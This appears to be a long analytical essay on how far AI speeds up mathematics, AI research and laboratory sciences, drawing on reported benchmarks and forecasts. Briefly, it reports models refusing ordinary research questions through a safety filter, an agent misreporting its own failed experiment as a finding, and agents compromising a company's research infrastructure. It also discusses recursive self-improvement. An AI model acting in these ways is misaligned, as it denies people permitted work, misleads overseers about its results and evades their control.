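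Gowers still doubted that the models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced a flood of results. OpenAI's 722 papers appeared two months later. Three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Goldberg, who works partly in theoretical computer science, did not believe until the end of July 2026 that AI could solve major problems. Within two months, AI could solve some difficult problems from a single prompt, including a few that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve.

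Goldberg considered the turning point to be OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement of 8 September, which came with a version of the proof in Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result on the same problem on 20 November. The Riemann proof, which Alpöge released the same day, overshadowed that result.

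The amount of human help behind these results varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude for months. So the hardest problem on the list still took sustained work by an expert.

### Theoretical physics and the need for experiments

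Much of theoretical physics is calculation and needs no laboratory, so AI labour should speed it up soon after mathematics. Checking the work is harder than in mathematics, because physicists' arguments are rarely formal enough for a proof checker, and other physicists have to check them by hand.

Physicists can calculate what a theory implies, but they still need experiments to test whether those implications are true. The Navier–Stokes proof establishes a result about a set of equations, but it does not show that water could ever behave as the result describes, because the equations assume a continuous fluid and real fluids consist of molecules. Similarly, even if AI systems wrote many new theories of particles, physicists would need accelerator data to test them. AI labour should therefore speed up working out the consequences of accepted theories and reanalysing existing measurements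 well before it speeds up the search for new laws.

### Solved problems and understanding

Mathematics may have sped up less than the list of results suggests, depending on what counts as progress. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many areas, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution reliably brought new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. If companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up, the field may gain little more than a true statement. The medallists fear that mass-producing such statements could "destroy fertile ground".

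Some evidence suggests that understanding has sped up much less than proving. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what used to take them hours. Mathematicians also spend time finding ideas for theorems and reorganising arguments until they are clear, and AI is still bad at parts of the process. By Amdahl's law, productivity would rise by 50% if AI did a third of the work almost instantly. This is one person's guess, but it fits the medallists' account better than the count of solved problems does.

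Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of aims. He is one of the mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems, rather than the reverse, and he does not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, so a machine's verified proof adds to what they can build on.

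People can use a result without understanding why it is true, both in mathematics and outside it. Number theorists had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer depend on an assumption. Engineers can run a faster algorithm without knowing why it works. Attackers can also exploit a weakness without understanding it, which is one reason to take seriously the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

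Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people without that understanding cannot work out what they need to know. He is probably right about new questions, since turning a practical difficulty into a mathematical problem takes a grasp of the mathematics. But an engineer who already has a well-posed problem can use the answer straight away. Applications of answers to existing questions could therefore speed up at once, while the supply of new questions lags behind.

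### What limits these fields now

Even the single prompts depend on a person choosing the problem and the ideas to build on. Goldberg's example of a prompt that now solves real research problems begins "Solve problem X, perhaps building on Y and Z". *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which predicts that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions and supplying key ideas. That prediction may underestimate how fast the models are improving. But the pace of progress in 2026 may also make them look more capable than they are, because AI systems have been working through a stock of famous, precisely stated problems that mathematicians built up over generations. Once the best of those problems are solved, progress will depend more on how quickly people or machines can find new ones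 worth solving.

Absorbing the results is slow as well. According to Torres, Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at twenty a day would take one person 34 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Some of the length is padding that software or people can remove. When the company Math Inc. formalised a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, pruning cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

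Credit has become a source of conflict. The medallists complained in their declaration that rushed announcements leave no time to cite earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement set off a dispute of this kind. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the day before the announcement, Buckmaster had announced a related result with Alpöge and accused OpenAI of misconduct. Buckmaster gave considerable credit for his own result to the ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

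Mathematicians have not agreed on a rule for crediting AI contributions to papers. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose such contributions. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans.

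These disputes affect the speed of the field because universities hire and promote mathematicians largely for what they have proved. If AI systems prove the theorems that used to start careers, young mathematicians will find it harder to show what they can do. Goldberg worries that this could leave no room for the people who would otherwise lead the subject in 20 years.

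## Does AI research speed up early, and does that speed up everything else?

Software has most of the advantages that helped mathematics speed up first. A programmer can run tests in seconds, and AI developers can train models on the results, much as they do with a proof checker. But passing a test establishes less than a valid proof does, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that code AI agents wrote at the time often passed automatic tests but rarely held up when people reviewed it by hand.

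AI research should be harder to speed up than other software work, but easier than laboratory sciences such as biology. It consists largely of writing software, but to find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which can occupy scarce chips for weeks. Small trials use less computing power, but a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. The advantage over biology is that an agent can start an experiment, watch it and analyse the results without any physical work.

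### Fast progress on tasks with clear goals

Some of the most striking gains in software have come from rewriting large programs in another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two. If that estimate is right, the rewrite went three to seven times faster, with fewer people. Rewriting suits AI unusually well because the old program already shows what the new one has to do.

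METR measures progress on a wider range of tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

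METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that the people who set the times came to them without background knowledge, like new hires. Someone who already knows the project would often be quicker. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can stand in for an employee for three days.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both count as tenfold gains. This makes the early part of METR's trend look more impressive than it was, but today's models are well past that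 range.

The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR's older set contained few tasks that long. Using that set in early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded from results like this that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too conservative. November's estimate of 27 hours was close to that forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

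AI is also getting better at choosing experiments, which matters more for AI research than writing code faster. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments each time, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

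### Why the same models fall short at real work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standard it sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six leading models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

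*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how such work went wrong in the previous month's round, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra gave those models so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Mistakes like these can make an experiment worthless even if the code is flawless.

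These results are compatible with METR's and TasteVal's because the work and the standards differ. METR's time horizon is based on a model succeeding half the time on tasks with clear goals, whereas Epoch's employees have to meet every requirement of a job whose goals are partly unstated. As Hong and colleagues point out, Epoch would reject or send back work that scored 65%, and someone would have to find and fix the mistakes. TasteVal tests judgement, but only within a problem that somebody has already chosen and set up.

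Training probably explains much of the difference. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that runs, but not for choosing a good research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. METR's November tests included a few tasks that can't be rewarded automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

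Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September 2026 the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's estimates from figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's AI use are much shorter, at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

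The direction of this finding is believable, but its size is not. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and METR's longest horizon for a public model was about that length at only 50% reliability. The companies' figures may also be too low. If a fifth of requests fail because the instructions are vague or the task is impossible, a model cannot reach 80% reliability, however short the tasks are. Naam discusses the impossible-task objection but still concludes that forecasters should rely on company data instead.

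### How much AI research has sped up so far

The best estimate comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI labour. If that's right, AI labour alone would have made progress between 1.5 and 2 times as fast.

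Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI has published data that point the same way. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code that the company had kept out of their training. That loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't mean that research has sped up sevenfold, because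 bigger training runs could have produced some of the improvement, and predicting OpenAI's code is only one of the things a model has to do.

Output per engineer has risen much more than progress has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold speedup in coding would only double the overall pace of progress if coding had taken 57% of the time, by Amdahl's law. People's impressions are also unreliable. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, although they felt faster.

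Well-informed forecasters expected less than a doubling. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Their surprise is a reason to take faster scenarios seriously, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

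### The feedback loop

AI research is the only field whose product can do more of the research. A faster proof of a theorem in number theory has no comparable effect on the supply of mathematicians. But if AI systems find a way to run models more efficiently, the same chips can run more AI systems doing research, which may find the next improvement sooner. AI research may also produce models that are better researchers.

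Forethought, the research group that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, has tried to estimate how far this loop could go without more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, AI software would at first progress 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further.

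Whether progress in AI software accelerates depends on a parameter called *r*. Each time the total amount of research ever done on AI software doubles, the efficiency of that software doubles *r* times. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires, and slows down if *r* is below 1, because the workforce grows more slowly.

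In this simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2<sup>(1−*r*)/*r*</sup> times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, a figure chosen for illustration.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

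An *r* slightly above 1 therefore makes a real difference only after many doublings, so an explosion within months is less likely than the 60% chance of acceleration. Progress also cannot accelerate forever, because software efficiency must have some limit.

The estimates of *r* are informed guesses, because past data can't determine its value. AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the improvements. If much of the improvement came from the chips, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the historical trend suggests.

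### Computing power as a bottleneck

More AI researchers would have more ideas to test but would have to share the same chips. Suppose half of the time in AI research goes on experiments that no amount of thinking can shorten. Infinitely fast thinking would then only double the pace. For research to go 8 times faster, Forethought's median, such experiments could take at most an eighth of the time. For it to go 32 times faster, they could take only about 3%. These shares are illustrative, but they show how much the forecast depends on experiments being a small part of the work or becoming much more productive. Jones's model, which has strong bottlenecks, gives the same reason to doubt the forecast.

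AI companies treat computing power as scarce. OpenAI says it limits research, and that this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models in part of its research fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models, which suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting.

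The proposal for a test called *TastyBench* describes research taste, the ability to pick the right experiment, as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher with good taste learns more from each run. If AI got 2.3 times as much out of every experiment, as Opus 5.5 did compared with the best human attempts in TasteVal, the ceiling in the example above would rise from 2 to 4.6. That is the best reason to think the bottleneck will ease. But TasteVal used eight tasks small enough for recruited experts to attempt, and the same advantage may not hold for the large training runs that use most of a company's chips.

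Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered support for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation the training used. An earlier outside estimate, by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. So AI can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs, as the feedback argument requires.

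Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because finding an efficient algorithm can take many experiments, even if the final model takes little computing to train. A company could need less computing for each model and still not have enough for research.

METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. The conclusion also concerns a company where people still do much of the work. A chip shortage that hardly matters when research is twice as fast could prevent further acceleration when it is eight times as fast.

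Companies may also slow down on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. If AI systems become harder to supervise as they do more of the research, checking them could become one of the slowest steps.

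On this evidence, AI research has already sped up, and it could plausibly speed up severalfold more before AI companies are limited by their chips. A sustained acceleration of 10 or 30 times would need AI to become far better at learning from few experiments. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. Efficiency in TasteVal has doubled repeatedly, but one year of data on eight tasks is a weak basis for predicting that much improvement.

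### What better AI does for other fields

Mathematicians, chemists and economists can all use the same general-purpose models, so an advance in AI research reaches many fields within months. Each field gets more capable AI labour, and more of it if the models are cheaper to run. No field other than AI research could speed up the rest so directly. The forecast therefore depends more on how fast AI research advances than on how early it speeds up relative to other fields.

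How much other fields gain depends partly on which abilities improve. A loop that trains models mainly on code and other checkable work may make them very good at programming but leave them poor at deciding which biological question to ask. In the short run, other fields also compete with AI research for chips. An AI company that expects its own research to compound has a reason to reserve its best models and much of its computing power for that research, so other scientists may have to wait.

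Even if AI improves equally at every kind of thinking, some fields will gain more than others. Compare the earlier examples of a desk-based project that is 95% thinking and an experimental one that is 10% thinking. When AI makes thinking 10 times faster, the desk-based project's speed-up is about six times the experimental one's. When AI makes thinking 100 times faster, the ratio grows to 15, because almost all of the further improvement goes to the desk-based project.

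The experimental project can catch up only if AI makes its experiments more informative or machines take over the physical work. If robots completed the experiments in half the time, the project's speed-up would rise from 1.1 to 2.2, far more than it gained from a tenfold improvement in thinking. Better AI could help design and control these robots, but someone would still have to build them and install them in laboratories, and they would not make cells grow faster.

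## How far can AI speed up chemistry, materials science and laboratory biology?

Laboratory research is a cycle in which scientists form a hypothesis, design an experiment, make the sample, measure it, analyse the data and use the results to form the next hypothesis. AI already makes forming hypotheses and analysing data much faster. Blekhman describes two systems that do this work. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses and proposes experiments. Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Both did in hours what would usually take a team weeks or months.

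The middle of the cycle is much harder to shorten. Suppose a biologist suspects that a certain gene makes mice age faster. An AI system could review the literature and draft the experiment in an afternoon. Approval for the animal work would take months, and so would breeding a colony with the right genes. The mice would then have to grow old before the biologist could see any effect. After that, the biologist would have to wait for time on a sequencing machine. Once the samples were sequenced, an AI system might analyse the results within an hour.

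Some of these delays are queues, which money and planning can remove. Blekhman gives the example of Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules uses AI to design drugs. The company got the rest of the speed by building its own animal facility, having protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. But some of the delay is the time biological effects take to appear. Even with mice ready for use, a 24-hour test can only detect effects that appear within 24 hours.

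Chemists comparing reaction conditions spend less time waiting than animal researchers do, because many reactions finish within a day and there are no animals to breed. Chemistry and cell-free biochemistry should therefore speed up well before animal research. To speed them up further, AI has to shorten the experimental stage, either by predicting results so well that scientists can skip experiments or by controlling robots that do the experiments faster.

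### Why AlphaFold worked

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best example of a prediction that replaces an experiment. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

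AlphaFold's training data took decades to collect. It came from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of experimentally measured structures that dates from 1971, and from genetic sequences in GenBank, which dates from 1982, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank). Governments and non-profits paid for both. The structures came in a standard format, and each showed the shape that a particular sequence folds into. The sequences of related proteins helped too, because two positions that change together from species to species often touch in the folded protein. Researchers could also compare methods in a regular competition to predict structures.

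AlphaFold therefore saved a great deal of serial time only because experimenters had already spent so much time on experiments. It is also least useful where it lacks training data. It predicts the fixed parts of proteins that resemble those it learned from, but reveals little about the "floppy" parts, which can be important to how a protein interacts with other molecules.

### More data or better instruments?

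Most of biology has nothing like the Protein Data Bank. In some areas the data exist, but each laboratory has used its own format, so they are hard to combine. IFP notes that, for reasons like this, datasets that cost millions of dollars often go largely unanalysed. In other areas, scientists could produce the data if somebody paid for enough well-defined experiments. In much of cell biology and neuroscience, they can't yet make the measurements. For example, no established method can follow many different molecules in one cell over time.

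IFP wants funders to set data standards, build shared repositories and support automated laboratories. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* likewise argues that Amodei's forecast of very fast progress in biology depends on faster experiments and better datasets.

Plesa (2026) argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that biology needs better instruments first. No current tool is fast, harmless to the cell and broad in what it measures. Researchers can use fluorescent tags to watch a living cell in real time, but they can tag only three or four proteins before the colours blend. RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes, but it destroys the cell and takes days. Researchers can sequence a new batch of cells at each time point, but they must then infer how cells change by comparing different ones, and the average may describe a sequence of changes that no single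 cell went through.

Plesa's model for a better instrument is the voltage clamp, which Hodgkin and Huxley used in work published in 1952. The clamp continuously measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and feeds in just enough current to hold it steady. That current shows how the channels in the membrane open and close. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations still predict nerve impulses, but they cover only one of the thousands of variables that describe a cell.

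AlphaFold counts against the strongest version of Plesa's argument, because it learned from static structures and became very useful. Plesa is more convincing about processes, such as how a white blood cell pursues bacteria, because a million snapshots of different dead cells don't show how one living cell corrects its course. IFP also recommends new instruments where existing ones can't produce the data, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much of biology needs them. In those areas, the speed-up will have to wait until somebody has invented the instrument and used it long enough to build a dataset.

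### Predicted crystals and real ones

Materials scientists got around a shortage of data by calculating many properties of crystals from quantum mechanics. The Materials Project, a public database, stores the results of such calculations. Google DeepMind used it to train GNoME, a model that proposes new crystals and predicts their properties much faster than the full calculation would. Researchers can therefore search among the huge number of materials made of four or more elements.

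But researchers can know that a crystal should be stable without knowing how to make it. IFP writes that a new functional material (one wanted for its electronic or optical properties) can take years to make, because researchers may have to build equipment and then search for the right temperature, pressure and ingredients. It also reports, citing a 2024 critique by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, that materials scientists doubt that most of the proposed crystals can be made, or that they would differ much from existing materials. The second doubt is more serious, because robots might eventually make the crystals, but that would achieve little if nobody had a use for them.

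The team at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the lab had made dozens of new materials in days without human help. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, as Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. The paper was corrected about two years after publication.

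Identifying a new powder is difficult. The A-Lab scans its products with X-rays and uses the pattern in which a crystal scatters them to identify it. But similar crystals have similar patterns, and a powder may be a mixture, so software can report a new crystal when the sample contains a known one. The robots made the samples in days, but establishing what they had made took far longer, so counting samples would have greatly overstated the speed-up.

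In battery tests, the A-Lab also measures how well materials conduct ions. Conductivity is a better guide to progress than novelty, because a battery maker can use a material that conducts well even if it isn't new. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, told Sisson that the goal is "a better material".

Other parts of materials science have different bottlenecks, according to IFP. Engineers who design components such as heat exchangers mostly wait for simulations, which AI can speed up directly. For structural materials such as metals, the bottleneck is linking a material's fine structure to its strength and other properties. Autonomous laboratories can help by making and testing many variants. Component design should therefore speed up first and functional materials last. AI can sometimes shorten slow tests too. In one case, a model greatly reduced the testing needed to assess how long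 batteries last by selecting the most informative measurements.

### Can AI predict what an experiment will show?

General-purpose models can attempt predictions in fields that have no specialised model like AlphaFold. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on 116 sets of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. The models had up to eight hours to rank the experiments in each set by result, such as how much product a reaction yielded. They could search the web and run simulations, but were not allowed to look up the answer. A perfect ranking scored 1, and random rankings averaged 0.

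On the 100 sets from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.478, though it completed only 44 of them. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431 at its medium setting. In a typical run, the model put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even such a modest ability could save experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 16 candidates and tests only the eight ranked highest. If the predictions and results both follow bell curves, a ranking with a score of 0.45 would place the best candidate among those eight about 80% of the time. Missing it about one time in five may be acceptable when screening catalysts, but not when looking for a rare side effect.

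These scores may understate what the models can do, because Tu and colleagues left out easy comparisons and chose most of the published sets partly for their difficulty. But the models did no better on the other 16 sets, which came from unpublished experiments and were not chosen using model scores. Models that completed at least nine of those 16 had average scores from 0.21 to 0.41.

Tu and colleagues detected no difference between the four disciplines. Scores depended much more on which property was being measured. When the models ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, they all scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked the same kind of electrolytes by the range of voltages they can withstand, they scored from −0.55 to 0.07, no better than guessing. A chemist may therefore be able to skip measuring a sample's conductivity but still need to measure its voltage range.

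More AI labour did not improve the predictions. Astra typically ran 4.8 times as long at its maximum setting as at its medium setting but scored no higher. The models' predictions also agreed with each other more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), so averaging the answers of a thousand agents would remove few of their errors. The predictions often relied on the assumption that a result would simply rise or fall with some property, or on a quantity that was easy to compute but did not determine the outcome.

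Safety rules also restrict AI labour in these fields. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56% of the published sets and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69%, including every one in medicine, because of Anthropic's filter for biological risk. The sets contained ordinary research questions, so for now some of the most capable models are least available in biology and medicine.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between fields, but it covered published advances instead of single experiments and used older models. When six models had to choose which of four approaches had led to an advance, they were right 65% of the time in environmental science, 64% in biology and neuroscience, 53% in AI and 48% in chemistry. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, their accuracy was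 close to chance in every field, from 46% in materials science to 52% in medicine. The models also expected advances to come later than they did.

The coin-toss result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the questions test whether a model can guess what scientists will publish. A model can save scientists an experiment without knowing that. In one question, GPT-5.4 had to say whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of compound strengthens painkillers in mice without worsening some of their side effects. It answered no because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then, which was sensible reasoning even though the answer was wrong.

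Human experts aren't good at predicting experimental results either. In *SciPredict* (2026), models without web access correctly predicted between 14% and 26% of results, and experts about 20%. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which of their predictions were correct. This is a serious weakness, because a scientist can safely skip an experiment only if the model's confidence is reliable. A model that was right a quarter of the time, and confident only in its correct predictions, would save more experiments than one that was right half the time but equally confident in all its predictions.

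Choosing the next experiment is a different skill. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them what to do next. Their answers were marked on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The laboratory may not always have made the best decision, so some answers marked wrong could have been good. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed. They seem to have had trouble working out which facts mattered, a problem that may be easier to fix than missing knowledge.

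### What autonomous laboratories do in 2026

AI can't yet predict the results of most experiments, but robots can run them faster. In summer 2025, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make a protein. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day. The best mixture cost about 40% less than a benchmark reported by a Stanford laboratory, and it is now on sale.

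The experiment suited automation unusually well. The protein glows green, so the robots could measure success quickly and clearly. The method also makes proteins outside living cells, so nobody had to wait for cells to grow. GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose new experiments. It is hard to know how much of the saving was due to GPT-5, since a simpler way of choosing the 36,000 tests might also have found a much cheaper mixture.

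AI companies are now working on more useful problems. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reported in October 2026 that agents connected to laboratory robots had found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets. Tight binding is a common early goal in drug discovery, and a laboratory can measure it without animals or patients. Finding out whether such a molecule treats cancer requires much slower experiments and then clinical trials.

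Automation is still out of reach for most laboratory work. The Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that robots mostly do chemistry and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. IFP thinks that automation is ideal for varying known conditions over a range to find the best result, but that exploratory work still needs people. It also thinks that an automated laboratory that could do everything would be almost impossible to build in most fields, because experiments differ too much.

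Investors are betting that this will change. R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world* reports that Lila Sciences has raised $235 million for its "AI Science Factories". The head of another company, Medra, says its robots can operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists already use. But one experiment often needs several instruments. If the robots could operate 75% of all instruments, they could fully run only about 24% of experiments that each used five instruments picked at random.

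Since March 2026, researchers anywhere have been able to send experiments to Ginkgo's robots from $39 per run, which is cheaper than building an automated laboratory. This could speed up a field more than a few very advanced laboratories would, because small university groups with good ideas could test them without buying equipment.

Autonomous laboratories also break down and make mistakes. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the A-Lab stops and alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely. GPT-5 once added so many new ingredients to its experiments that the designs called for a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's technicians noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger volume. Both problems were easy to see, but *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists others that are harder to detect, including contamination,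 mixed-up samples and conditions that drift over time. An undetected error is especially harmful in an autonomous laboratory because the software uses each result to choose the next experiment.

### Skill that isn't in the protocol

Robots work best when engineers can describe every movement in advance, so work that depends on tacit knowledge is hard to automate. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research in laboratories or in the field. Scientists who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion, for instance, know by feel how to handle the capsules, and a video would not record what they feel.

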